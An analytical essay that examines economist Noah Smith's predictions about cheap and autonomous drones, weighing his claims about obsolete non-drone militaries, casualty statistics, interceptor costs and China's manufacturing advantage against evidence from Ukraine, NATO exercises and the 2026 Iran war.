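# Noah Smith on drones, AI and the future of warfare

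## What did Noah Smith predict about drones, and how well has it held up?

Noah Smith is an American economics writer. His newsletter, Noahpinion, publishes about five posts a week, mostly on economics but also on technology and geopolitics. Smith writes in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?* that he studied physics in college, earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg until late 2021, when he left to write the newsletter full time. He calls himself a techno-optimist and a center-left liberal. He also favors industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, and he began writing about weapons partly because of this interest. He has said more than once that he has no expertise in military technology.

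Smith has argued for over a decade that cheap drones will displace soldiers and the expensive weapons of the last century. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. A Shahed is a much larger Iranian drone with a combustion engine that flies a long way and destroys itself by crashing into its target. Electronic warfare jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals that such weapons depend on. It works well enough against FPV drones that pilots now control some of them through long spools of fiber-optic cable, as Smith explains in his November 2025 essay *The future of war is the future of society*.

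Smith's original forecast was about autonomous drones. Autonomy is the degree to which a drone finds, chooses or attacks a target without a human steering it.

### The Quartz essay

Smith made the forecast in an essay for the business site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. It opens in 1400, when, by his account, battlefields were dominated by horse archers, noblemen who had trained for war all their lives. Then farmers with guns and two weeks' training began shooting them off their horses. Guns were cheap and easy to learn to use, so military success came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Smith calls the centuries since then the Age of the Gun, and he thinks they were also the age of "People Power". Even Stalin and Mao needed popular support to stay in charge, he writes, and their regimes softened once people had seen through them.

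Smith argued that infantry has remained a bargain. Tanks, bombers and artillery can slaughter infantry, but they are so expensive that guerrillas with AK-47s can still wear down a rich country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. An autonomous drone would change that because it needs neither a soldier nor a pilot. If automation kept getting cheaper, Smith reasoned, drone armies might one day cost less than infantry "at any scale", from a village skirmish to a war between great powers. He expected drones able to fight people unaided "sometime in the next couple of decades", but said the drones of the day were "just remote-control weapons, operated by humans."

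Smith then argued that once robots are better value than human soldiers, their owners, whom he calls the Robot Lords, can ignore everyone else, and a tyranny no longer has to fear a change in public opinion. He connected this to the more familiar worry about automation and jobs. If machines do most of the work, the usual remedy is to tax their owners and pay everybody else, but owners with private armies can refuse to pay. He compared the result to the "resource curse" of countries such as Saudi Arabia, whose governments earn their money from natural resources instead of their people's labor and spend heavily on preventing revolt. He conceded that the gun was only one candidate for what freed the peasants, and that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship might have done so instead.

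In *If you are worried about inequality now*, the economist Arnold Kling gave a low probability to a future in which drone owners simply repress everyone else, because the owners would also be fighting each other. A commenter under his post asked why the Robot Lords would run huge farms at all, if not to sell food to the masses. Kling's point weakens the case for a single, permanent ruling class, but it gives less reason to think ordinary people would be better off. Medieval lords fought one another constantly, and their peasants gained little political power from it, so rivalry among drone owners would help ordinary people only if the owners needed them for something.

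In November 2025 and again in *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (2026), Smith dated the essay to 2013, but the evidence points to March 2014. The Quartz text mentions an Army proposal to replace thousands of soldiers with robots, an idea General Robert Cone floated in January 2014. Army News Service's *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say* (2014) reported his remarks on January 22, and Evan Ackerman covered them for IEEE Spectrum in *U.S. Army Considers Replacing Thousands of Soldiers With Robots*. A bibliographic record dates the version on Smith's own blog, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, to March 11, 2014, and First Things summarized the essay six days later in *The New Gunpowder* (2014). In 2021, Smith himself gave the year as 2014. Counting from then, the "couple of decades" in his prediction runs out in about 2034.

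### Karabakh and the balloons

Smith returned to the subject in *The future of war is bizarre and terrifying*, which dates from May 2021, since it describes that month's ransomware attack on the largest US oil pipeline as having happened "just the other day". By then Azerbaijan had beaten Armenia in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, using drones bought from Turkey and Israel to destroy tanks, artillery and transport vehicles. "I watched my vision come true," Smith wrote. That overstated how well he had predicted the war. The Quartz essay had imagined small quadrotors flushing gunmen out of buildings and jungles. Azerbaijan's drones were fuel-burning aircraft, as he pointed out, and were used against vehicles. One reader replied that Azerbaijan had been lucky to face an opponent whose equipment was mostly aging Soviet stock.

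Smith still put autonomous drone swarms (many drones that coordinate with one another) in the future, and he said that very fast improvements in jamming or in directed-energy weapons such as lasers might prove his forecast wrong. Much of the essay is about other things, including his fear that cyberattacks, propaganda, biological weapons and assassin drones would let countries harass each other indefinitely without quite provoking a war.

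*Welcome to the UFO wars* followed in mid-February 2023, days after American jets shot down a Chinese spy balloon and then three smaller objects. Smith explained that drones were multiplying because unmanned vehicles need propulsion, guidance and communication, and cheap lithium-ion batteries, AI and wireless networks had improved all three at about the same time. He was interested in drones because he had been reading about the industries in which the United States competes with China. He had come to think that national security, more than jobs or climate change, would push the country from laissez-faire toward industrial policy. By then Ukrainian quadcopters were dropping explosives on Russian soldiers, and Smith was "sad to say" he had predicted it. He wrote that AI would "eventually" allow full autonomy.

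### Three waves of war

By November 2025, Smith had expanded the forecast into a theory of history. He identifies three great waves of war in the last thousand years, each with its own package of weapons. The Mongols and their imitators waged the first in the 1200s and 1300s with bows and stirrups. The second, in the 1600s, was fought with gunpowder and included the Thirty Years' War in Europe and the fall of the Ming dynasty in China. The third consisted of the world wars and communist revolutions of the 1900s, fought with planes, tanks and metal ships.

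Smith is interested in why new weapons take so long to change war. Most of the Mongols' equipment was about a thousand years old, and cannon and muskets long predated the worst of the gunpowder wars. He argues that societies had to reorganize before they could make full use of these weapons. Genghis Khan introduced writing and promotion by merit, which helped scattered commanders cooperate when they might have defected. European states learned to tax and borrow enough to support armies that grew from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Smith draws here on Paul Kennedy, who noted that the winners tended to be the best tax collectors, and Charles Tilly, who argued that regimes survived by building bureaucracies to raise the money. The modern corporation, better logistics and continuous research followed in the twentieth century. Smith expects the next package to combine AI with what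 he calls the electric tech stack, which is the batteries, motors and power electronics inside drones and electric cars. He predicts that war will then need more capital and knowledge and less labor, and that countries that refuse to adapt will lose.

One unpleasant adaptation Smith contemplates is censorship. Every wave needed new means of persuasion, such as the printing press or the radio, and he suspects that China is managing social media better than its rivals, at least for the purposes of war. He writes that its censorship may be "the only way to keep a modern nation from fracturing", though he hopes it isn't. In 2021 he made the milder point that closed societies might have an advantage in propaganda because they police their own networks while open ones leave theirs exposed. Neither essay names a country that fought better because of censorship. Censorship also has a drawback, since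 a government that silences bad news may stop hearing it.

Smith bases his theory on three cases and is fairly modest about it. He mentions that others blame climate change, trade patterns or population growth, and he calls military technology only "one big plausible factor". But the delay between the invention of weapons and the wars, which he treats as a finding, is a problem for the theory. If the bow and the stirrup had been available for a millennium, they cannot explain why the conquests came in the 1200s. The explanation must be something that changed shortly beforehand, which by his own account was social organization, with the weapons as a background condition. A theory that allows a lag of one century in one case and ten in another will also fit almost any sequence of events. Some of the details are shaky too. Smith says that cannon and muskets were invented a century before the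 wars of the 1600s, then says that firearms and artillery were in wide use by the 1400s. And the Khitan and the Jurchen, both from beyond China's northern frontier, had taken territory in northern China before Genghis Khan was born.

A reader of the essay made a different point about gunpowder, summarizing *The Gunpowder Age* by the historian Tonio Andrade. Chinese cities had packed-earth walls five to ten meters thick. Early guns were useless against them, so the Chinese developed incendiaries and weapons for use against people. European walls were thin stacked stone that even crude cannon could knock down, which gave Europeans a reason to keep improving their cannon. On this account, gunpowder weapons developed differently in the two places because of what each society had already built, so societies shape weapons as well as being shaped by them.

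Andrade distrusts grand schemes in this field more generally. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, Andrade (2016) compared recent work on China's military history with two models of the rise of the West, both far more elaborate than a list of three waves. Smith had quarreled with historians over related matters in August 2022, when he challenged how they bring their knowledge into public debate. The military historian Bret Devereaux replied in *On the Wisdom of Noah Smith* (2022), siding with a commenter who had said that historians tend to be wary of theorizing, and the three waves are a fair example of the kind of theorizing that makes them wary.

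The economist Brad DeLong thinks Smith is "broadly right" about drones but has a different chronology. DeLong (2026), in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, argues that massed infantry and cavalry began losing their dominance in about 1810, and that success in attack then came to depend on very expensive forces such as battleships and bomber fleets. Smith could answer that infantry still wore down countries with such forces, as in Afghanistan. His own two histories are harder to reconcile. In 2014 he wrote that the gun freed the common man, but in 2025 he wrote that gunpowder built the tax-collecting state. Both may be true if rulers who needed their subjects' money and sons had to bargain for them, but Smith does not make that connection.

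Even so, states that failed to copy a rival's way of organizing for war risked defeat. This narrower claim is enough to support Smith's advice to the United States.

### Scoring the forecast

In November 2025 Smith called his prediction "utterly vindicated". A good part of it has come true. When he first made it, people told him that electronic warfare would stop drones and that drones would lack the firepower to dominate a battlefield. The war in Ukraine has contradicted them. Smith quotes the analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that drones cause most of the daily casualties there and that very little infantry is in forward positions, though Kofman adds that artillery still matters, especially in bad weather. Smith, an economist with no military background, deserves credit for foreseeing that small armed quadrotors would be a major weapon years before most people did.

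However, the drones that took over were piloted, the kind Smith had set aside. In the same essay that claims vindication, he writes that drones are "still piloted by humans", which leaves them open to jamming, keeps their operators fairly near the front and limits how many can fly at once. This matters because his original argument was that drones would undercut infantry by removing the human, and a piloted drone still needs a skilled person within the enemy's reach. According to Kofman, casualties have shifted from infantry toward drone operators and supply troops, so people are still fighting and dying, but in different jobs. Smith also reports that armies increasingly regard the drone as "the infantryman's basic weapon", which is good evidence that a soldier with drones beats one without them but does little to show that soldiers are obsolete.

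Drones also spread for somewhat different reasons than Smith gave. He says he needed only two facts: AI keeps improving, and machines are generally cheaper than people, whose cost rises as economies grow. Those facts would predict autonomous drones, but piloted drones arrived first, and they depended more on the cheap batteries and wireless links that Smith described in 2023. The Quartz essay did mention falling prices in robotics, and that part held up well. Still, because his reasoning only partly matched what happened, his success here is a somewhat weaker reason to trust his next forecast.

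Autonomous armies cheaper than infantry have not yet appeared, but the deadline is still about eight years away, so it would be unfair to count this as a miss. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical study, disputes that war is heading that way at all. It argues that when technological equals fight for survival, each side matches the other's escalation until only large numbers of humans can decide the war. The study is a useful warning against assuming that an early lead in machines will last. But it draws on past wars, in which no machine could do a soldier's whole job, and Smith predicts that one will.

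The political half of Smith's forecast has the least evidence behind it. So far cheap drones have mostly helped the weaker party, and the title of Matthew Petti's 2026 article in Reason, *How drones went from tools of the powerful to weapons of the masses*, is the reverse of Smith's prediction. This does not refute him, since a piloted drone still needs someone willing to fly it, and the Robot Lords were frightening because their weapons needed nobody. But it does mean that the war in Ukraine cannot vindicate that part of the essay. Smith may recognize this, as the long extract he reprinted in 2025 leaves out People Power and the Robot Lords.

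## Why does he say armies without drones are obsolete, and is he right?

In *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, published on May 19, 2026, Smith writes that "every military that is not centered around drones is obsolete." His reason is that drones are so cheap to make in large numbers that they can overwhelm any more expensive system. He cites battlefield statistics from Ukraine and a NATO exercise as evidence that this is already happening.

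Most of the prices Smith cites come from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells software for guiding drones. Smith interviewed him in April 2026 for the Latent Space podcast episode *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*. Azhnyuk knows the drone war firsthand, but he also earns money when armies buy drones.

### The price of a kill

Azhnyuk puts an FPV drone at about $500 and a tank from the German manufacturer Rheinmetall at about $5 million, so one tank costs as much as 10,000 drones. He also compares a $400 drone with a $4,000 standard artillery shell, and a $3 million anti-drone laser with the 6,000 drones the same money would buy.

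Comparing these prices also requires knowing how often each weapon works. If every drone has the same chance of destroying its target, the average cost per kill is the price of one drone divided by that chance. Azhnyuk says that one Ukrainian drone operator's success rate rose from 20% to 71% once software steered the drone over the last few hundred meters. At $500 a drone, that cuts the cost per success from $2,500 to about $700. Prices can also change. The fiber-optic cable that some drones use went from about $4 to $32 a kilometer in early 2026 because data centers were buying it up. At that price, a 20-kilometer spool costs $640, more than the drone.

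Drones are a cheap way to destroy tanks under almost any assumption. Azhnyuk thinks about a dozen would finish off an American Abrams. Even if that means a dozen hits, and only one drone in five gets through, the attacker spends $30,000. But mines and shoulder-fired rockets have also been far cheaper than tanks for decades, and armies kept buying tanks because they needed something that could carry a large gun across open ground under fire. The low cost of destroying tanks is a reason to protect them better or use them less, but it makes them obsolete only if something else can do their job. Azhnyuk told Smith that the tank's usefulness is "diminishing", but that armor still matters and new defenses might revive the tank.

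The comparison with artillery is weaker. Azhnyuk says an FPV drone is perhaps "three orders of magnitude", or a thousand times, more useful than artillery. The tenfold difference in price accounts for only one of those three orders. Suppose a $400 drone succeeds one time in five, so each kill costs $2,000. For artillery to be a thousand times worse, each kill would have to cost $2 million, or 500 shells. That may be true of unguided fire at scattered soldiers, but Azhnyuk gives no figure for it, nor for the gun's wear and vulnerability, which he also mentions. He also told Smith that a drone lacks a shell's firepower and that "it's not one-to-one comparison still", a caveat that Smith's essay leaves out.

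Ukraine's own figures give a better idea of the real cost. Its Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, estimate that they spend about $882 per confirmed strike on enemy personnel, according to UNITED24 Media. In March 2026 Ukrainian drones flew about 11,000 sorties a day and hit 151,207 targets over the month, according to military figures in Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production*. That is a little over two sorties per hit, or roughly $900 to $1,100 at Azhnyuk's prices, so the $882 estimate is plausible. However, a hit may only wound a soldier or damage a vehicle, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the pilots and the reconnaissance drones that find the targets.

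The laser is the most interesting of Azhnyuk's examples because the prices matter least. At a trade show, he asked about a 10-kilowatt model that needed about three seconds to bring down a drone. If it reaches 2 kilometers and the drones fly at 100 kilometers an hour, they cover the distance in 72 seconds. The laser can stop 24 of them in that time if it never misses and switches targets instantly. A 25th drone would get through, so a wave costing $12,500 could reach a $3 million machine. Azhnyuk's point therefore holds with far fewer than the 6,000 drones that $3 million would buy.

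But the attacker needs the drones to arrive together. Against smaller groups, the laser could keep firing indefinitely, and after 250 waves of 24 it would have destroyed drones worth as much as its own price. So the outcome depends on whether the attacker can send 25 at once, which is hard when each drone has its own pilot and will become much easier if software can fly them. A laser that needed only one second per drone would stop 72 in a wave. Smith expects lasers to guard important sites alongside guns and nets, which seems about right.

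### What Ukraine's numbers measure

Smith writes that Ukraine has recently inflicted casualties at rates "as high as 5 to 1" and that drones cause around 96% of them. He also writes that Ukraine went from a few thousand FPV drones a day to around 60,000 in one year.

The 96% comes from a tally for March 2026 that President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on April 3, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026). The tally covers 35,351 Russians killed or seriously wounded, and officials confirmed every case on video under a bonus program, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Drones eliminates over 35,000 occupiers in March* (2026). Units earn points for each confirmed strike that they can exchange for drones and other equipment, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*. Requiring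 video makes it difficult to invent a casualty, but it probably tilts the count toward drones, because a drone films its own approach, while a shell that lands in a wood at night may kill people nobody sees.

Other Ukrainian figures are lower. Officials attributed roughly 70% of Russian casualties to drones in spring 2025, according to Briefly's *Drones carried out over 80% of all Ukrainian battlefield hits against Russia*. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* gave 60% for FPV drones alone. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, credited drones with about 60% of all "fire damage" and artillery with the rest, according to Odessa Journal's *Drones account for about 60% of the total fire damage*. Most Ukrainian army estimates are lower still, attributing between a quarter and a half of Russian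 losses in people and equipment directly to drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drones Killing Russian Troops Faster Than Kremlin Can Recruit New Ones*.

These figures measure different things, so they can't show a rise from 60% to 96%. Azhnyuk's own estimate for FPV drones is 70 to 80%. Drones very likely cause most Russian casualties, but a share of 60 to 80% is easier to defend than Smith's number, and his argument would be just as good with 70%.

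The 5-to-1 ratio probably comes from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who gave it in Washington in April. Stubb was talking about soldiers killed, while Smith applies the ratio to casualties, which include the wounded. Breaking Defense's *1:5 kill ratio* (2026) compared it with a January estimate of 2 or 2.5 to 1 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Stubb later told a Swiss newspaper that the ratio was 8 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in December, according to the Wall Street Journal. These figures vary so much that the ratio is at best a rough guide. It also reflects Russian tactics, not only Ukrainian drones, since Azhnyuk describes Russian commanders sending men forward without armor and even on crutches.

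The figure of 60,000 drones a day can't be right. That rate would use up almost 22 million drones a year, but Ukraine made at least 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025, about 11,000 a day, and planned 7 million for 2026, about 19,000 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, expected FPV drones to make up just over 2 million of the 4.5 million drones it forecast for 2025.

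Reports of actual use are also far below 60,000. A Ukrainian official put Ukraine's use at about 9,000 drones a day in October 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). Euromaidan Press reported that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and Ukraine launched about 50% more, which is some 15,000 a day for Ukraine. Smith's figure is about four times too high. Ukraine's drone use has been growing quickly, but by far less than twentyfold in a year.

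This war is also weak evidence of what happens to an army without drones, because both sides have them. Russia's hundreds of thousands of FPV drones a month haven't stopped it from losing men at a terrible rate. The exercise Smith cites is a closer test.

### Ten Ukrainians in Estonia

In May 2025, NATO held an exercise called Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia, with more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries. Ukrainian drone experts took part, some of them on loan from the front. Smith quotes a news story from February 2026 about one scenario, in which a battle group of several thousand, including a British brigade and an Estonian division, tried to attack. A participant who played the enemy recalled that the troops walked around undisguised and left their tents and vehicles in the open. A team of about ten Ukrainians then mock-destroyed 17 armored vehicles in about half a day and carried out 30 strikes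 on other targets. Aivar Hanniotti, an unmanned systems expert, said that the opposing side eliminated two battalions in a day, and that NATO's forces never took out the opposing side's drone teams.

Exercises are much better at revealing habits than at measuring destruction. The troops at Hedgehog behaved as though nobody could see them, which would have killed many of them in Ukraine, and their commanders could only have learned this by losing. But nobody in an exercise finds out whether a warhead would have exploded or gone through the armor, and Azhnyuk says that in practice drones sometimes hit without exploding. At his rate of a dozen drones per tank, destroying 17 tanks would take about 200 drones, and ten pilots flying half-hour missions without a break would need about ten hours to launch that many. Lighter vehicles need fewer drones, but the tally probably still overstates how much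 the attackers would have destroyed.

Hedgehog also doesn't show whether the problem was the army's equipment or its training. Camouflage, dispersal and its own drone teams might have saved much of the battle group, even with the same armored vehicles. Smith goes much further, writing that the US military would have easily beaten Russia's two years earlier, but that "the reverse is probably true" now. One scenario in a ground exercise is weak evidence for that, because a war between the United States and Russia would depend heavily on aircraft and long-range missiles.

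### Shaheds and Patriots

The 2026 Iran war gives Smith better evidence about the United States, though it concerns a different kind of drone. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Michael Horowitz and Kahn, puts the Shahed-136's cost at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometers. It compares a $35,000 drone with an advanced Patriot interceptor, which costs roughly $4 million, more than 100 times as much. Even the Coyote, a cheaper American interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot.

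Some defenders made the cost ratio worse. Ukrainian advisers were astonished to see Arab militaries fire eight Patriots at a single drone, according to a Times of London report cited in Reason's *America Spent a Fortune Shooting Down Cheap Drones*. The eight missiles cost $32 million, about a thousand times as much as the drone.

The cost-exchange ratio also has to include the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed, so spending $4 million to save a $100 million radar is sensible. Running out of interceptors is the more serious danger. By March 2, shortly after the war began, the United Arab Emirates reported that Iran had aimed 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles at it. Horowitz and Kahn note that Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. The main round of fighting ended in April with 14 Americans dead and 409 wounded. Reason reports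 that by the end, Iran was hitting more often with smaller barrages because its opponents had used up so much ammunition.

Not all of this evidence favors drones. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that Israel used four-fifths of its Arrow interceptors in little more than two weeks, but Arrow is designed to stop ballistic missiles. Drones and missiles together caused the shortage, and the missiles are among the expensive weapons that Smith thinks drones are replacing.

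Ukraine has meanwhile found a cheaper way to stop Shaheds, using small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026). Even at $5,000 each, a defender could use up to seven on one $35,000 Shahed without spending more than the attacker. Interceptor drones made 70% of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026, Just Security reports. The advantage may not last, because Russia is switching to faster, jet-powered Shaheds and Ukraine has to design faster interceptors to catch them.

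On the front line, soldiers rely on jammers, nets over the roads and shotguns. Smith thinks little of shotguns and quotes Azhnyuk's remark that the "average non-Rambo will just die." He also quotes Azhnyuk saying that shotguns have brought down hundreds of drones, maybe thousands. But he leaves out that Azhnyuk, when asked why shotguns weren't very good, first answered, "They're pretty good." Azhnyuk did agree that an ordinary soldier's odds are low.

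Cheaper defenses make the attacking drone less dominant than Smith suggests. But the best of these defenses is itself a drone, and an army without drones must either fire missiles at Shaheds or let them through. This need for drones in defense supports Smith's case better than the price of a tank does.

### Would air power change the result?

A reader of Smith's essay objected that Russia and Ukraine are fighting a "weird, even antiquated trench war" because neither can dominate the sky. The reader argued that nobody would be making such claims about drones if either country could do what the US Air Force does.

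The facts behind this objection are sound. Russia lost nearly a dozen modern fighters and bombers in the first two weeks of the invasion and soon stopped flying beyond the front line (Meduza, 2025). It has only a few hundred modern aircraft, and they fly far fewer sorties than Western coalitions flew over Iraq and Yugoslavia, according to a separate Meduza article (2025). Russia never suppressed Ukraine's air defenses, so its jets drop glide bombs from dozens of kilometers behind the line.

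The best reply is in a paper Smith recommends, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). Ukraine's former defense minister, Andriy Zagorodnyuk, argues there that control of the air can now differ by altitude. Fighter jets may control the upper layers while thousands of small drones keep watching and attacking from a few hundred meters up or less. Air superiority would then no longer guarantee that troops below can move safely.

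The Iran war supports his claim about long-range drones, because Iran kept launching Shaheds despite heavy American and Israeli bombing. The war didn't test his claim about FPV drones, because no American army had to advance through them. FPV crews usually launch from about 10 kilometers behind the line and depend on a constant supply of drones, batteries and explosives. An air force that could destroy the depots and roads behind them might cut off those supplies, or might help an army break through before a static front formed. Zagorodnyuk would answer that the crews are too numerous and scattered for this to work. Neither side has a real example to support its argument.

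Smith's argument also has a problem with range, especially at sea. Azhnyuk says that FPV drones commonly strike at 30 to 40 kilometers, and that one carrying 20 kilometers of cable can lift only a kilogram or two of explosives. They pose little threat to a warship hundreds of kilometers away. Ukraine's uncrewed boats have shown that drones can threaten ships, but these boats are larger and more expensive than FPV drones. Smith's case tends to combine the price of an FPV drone with the reach of a Shahed, which costs 40 to 100 times as much. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the word "drone" now covers so many weapons that it makes each one harder to judge.

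### Obsolete or incomplete

Smith's title is about militaries without drones, but in the essay he treats any military that isn't centered on them as obsolete. By that standard, as he acknowledges, China's armed forces are obsolete too. Hardly any country apart from Ukraine and Russia would meet it.

The people Smith relies on don't go as far as he does. Zagorodnyuk says that armor and artillery remain necessary and that drones change the balance among weapons. Kofman observed that artillery keeps firing in weather that grounds small drones. When Smith and his co-host raised the end of the rifleman, Azhnyuk answered, "I'm not seeing that very close." Ukrainian commanders had told him that retaking land with a couple of thousand people involves dozens of types of drones, as well as tanks, aircraft, reconnaissance and logistics. Smith quotes this interview at length in his essay, but he declares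 there that the age of the human infantryman is "rapidly drawing to a close."

The weaker claim, that drones have become indispensable, has much better support. An army fighting on land today without drones and without cheap ways to stop the enemy's would be as badly off as one without radios. The difference between the two claims affects what governments should buy. If tanks and manned aircraft are obsolete, a government should stop paying for them. If they are still useful but not enough on their own, it should keep some of them, buy drones and interceptors in very large numbers, and retrain everyone. Britain's 2025 defense review chose the second course, calling for a "high-low" mix of expensive and cheap weapons.

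DeLong largely agrees with Smith. He thinks an army skilled with drones would wear down one that isn't, but says he doesn't know what war will look like once both sides are skilled. He wonders whether it will resemble the Western Front of the First World War, but with killer robots, and whether whichever side can keep replacing its batteries, motors and chips will win.

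## Why does he think China could out-produce America, and what would he do about it?

Russia and Ukraine use up drones by the million, so a country that fights this way has to keep making them. Smith thinks China could do that in a long war and the United States could not. He developed this argument in four essays between 2023 and 2025, starting with shells and ships and ending with drone parts.

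### The lost arsenal

The title of Smith's *People are realizing that the Arsenal of Democracy is gone* borrows Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 phrase for American war production. The essay seems to date from late 2023, since Smith treats that autumn's Pentagon report on China as new. In the Second World War, the United States built twice as many large ships as all the other combatants combined. By the time Smith wrote, even at full effort it could make only a ninth as many artillery shells as it could have in 1995, and China could build 200 times as many ships as the United States. Smith thought his point would hold even if these figures were exaggerated threefold. The ship comparison is hard to interpret, because China's yards mostly build cargo ships and can't necessarily build warships.

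By "arsenal", Smith means how much equipment a country could make during a long war. A large defense budget doesn't guarantee high output. Only about a third of US defense spending goes to research and new weapons, and the defense industry's workforce fell from 3 million in 1985 to 1.1 million. The Iran war supported his argument, at least for missiles. The United States can use up advanced munitions in weeks, but its industry needs years to replace them, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). American factories make only 96 missiles a year for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the country is as short of components as of factories.

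In December 2024, in *Manufacturing is a war now*, Smith extended the argument to trade. He imagined a war in which China and the United States use up their stockpiles within weeks, and the side that can make more then wins. If America couldn't make enough, it would have to choose between nuclear escalation and defeat. Other countries would see this coming, so most of them would give China what it wanted without a fight. Smith therefore treats China's subsidies for cars, batteries and ships as a kind of attack, in which cheap goods flood the world and put rival manufacturers out of business while democracies notice only the low prices.

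Smith's main evidence was a forecast by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization that China's share of world manufacturing would rise from 6% in 2000 to 45% in 2030. He concluded that even the rest of the world together might not be able to defeat China in a war of production. But the same forecast leaves the rest of the world with 55%. Manufacturing share is also only a rough guide to who could make more weapons, because it includes goods such as sofas and shampoo. The narrower claim that China could out-produce the United States has better support. Liza Tobin (2025), a former White House adviser on China, told a congressional commission that China's industry positions it to outmatch American wartime production in a long conflict.

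Smith has since changed his mind about the forecast. As recently as June 2026, he wrote in *China is winning the other tech race* that China was clearly dominating electric technology. In November, he called 35 or 36% a more reasonable estimate for 2030 in *Why I’m becoming a China bear* (Smith, 2026), which would leave everyone else with nearly twice China's output. He still thinks dominating manufacturing might bring automatic victory in a long war. But he no longer feels "desperate urgency" about measures such as export controls and alliances, which he now sees more as insurance. His biggest reason is AI, but he also cites the limits of China's subsidies and the state of its politics.

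### Bombers, battleships and trucks

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked Russia's strategic bombers at their bases with small quadcopters, which trucks had secretly carried across Russia to near the airfields. Two days later, in *How Chinese drones could defeat America* (2025), Smith compared the raid to the Battle of Taranto in 1940, when aircraft from a British carrier disabled three Italian battleships in harbor. Britain failed to learn from its success. A year later it sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* to deter Japan, and Japanese planes sank both. Smith fears that the United States, with its $13 billion carriers and $350 million fighters, will make the same mistake. He imagines a hundred shipping containers in America releasing swarms of Chinese drones without warning.

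The comparison is a good warning that parked aircraft need shelters and better guards, but a weaker case for mass production. Spiderweb used 117 drones, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. A small workshop could build that many, and the operation depended mostly on secrecy. The ships sunk in 1941 were also under way at sea, and Spiderweb did not test small drones against such targets. The aircraft carrier, which replaced the battleship, was also a very expensive platform.

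Smith's larger worry was that America couldn't build such drones in large numbers if China stopped selling the parts. He listed the parts as plastic, simple computer chips, motors and batteries, and said that only the chips were still plentiful in the United States. China had 77% of the world's battery-making capacity in 2022. It also makes most of the magnets in electric motors. Its recent limits on exports of the rare earth metals used in those magnets had caused chaos in several American industries.

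### The Electric Tech Stack

Smith (2025), in *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack*, turned this list into a plan. Besides batteries and motors, the stack includes power electronics, the circuits that turn a battery's power into a form the motors can use. Drones are easy to assemble, he argues, so controlling the supply of parts is "the whole ball game." The same parts go into cars, robots and household appliances, so a company that makes one of these products can move into another. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, for example, quickly became one of the country's leading makers of electric cars.

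Smith argues that electric cars matter to the military because armies buy too few drones in peacetime to support a large battery or motor industry, but car buyers can support one. He therefore described Republican plans to end subsidies for electric cars and batteries as disarming America's future drone force. Companies canceled more battery projects in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined.

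He credits much of this idea to Sam D'Amico, the founder of Impulse Labs, a startup that makes stoves with built-in batteries. Smith disclosed in a footnote that he has invested in the company. Both men could gain from the policies Smith recommends, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### How many batteries does a drone army need?

A common FPV drone battery stores roughly 180 watt-hours (about 22 volts times 8 amp-hours). If each of the 4 million drones Ukraine made in 2025 had carried one, they would have needed about 0.7 gigawatt-hours of cells, enough for fewer than 10,000 electric cars. The International Energy Agency put US battery-making capacity at more than 200 gigawatt-hours a year in 2024, so the drones would have used about a third of 1% of that. Even with five batteries per drone, the share would stay below 2%.

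A reader of Noahpinion had made this objection in reply to the December 2024 essay, arguing that batteries "aren't the limiting factor here." The reader was right about the total amount, but car factories mostly make large cells meant to last for years, while an FPV drone needs small, light cells that can discharge in minutes. Converting a production line takes time, but drones need so little capacity that a few specialized factories could supply a very large force. Power electronics have a similar problem. Another reader pointed out that the largest drones need a few kilowatts and some electric cars up to a megawatt, and concluded that the two require different skills.

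Motors look like a more serious bottleneck. Four million quadcopters need 16 million of them, and their magnets depend on rare earths, most of which China mines and refines. Frames matter less than Smith suggested. He put China's share of injection molding at about 82%, though he admitted that estimates vary widely. A reader replied that attack drones have carbon-fiber frames. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that carbon fiber is also a bottleneck, because producers can't quickly make more of it. That is mainly a problem for larger aircraft, since a cheap FPV frame doesn't need the aerospace-grade material that only a few firms make.

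So the link from electric cars to drones is weaker than Smith claims. America could lose most of its electric-car industry and still have enough battery capacity for its drones. Other customers can also keep battery factories open. Ford, for example, whose retreat from electric cars Smith describes in *America must embrace the Electric Age, or fall behind*, decided to convert a battery plant to make storage batteries. The car industry would help more with motors, and with engineers who know how to make millions of identical parts cheaply. Smith also makes a good case that a broad electric industry would help the rest of American manufacturing, but that argument is economic rather than military.

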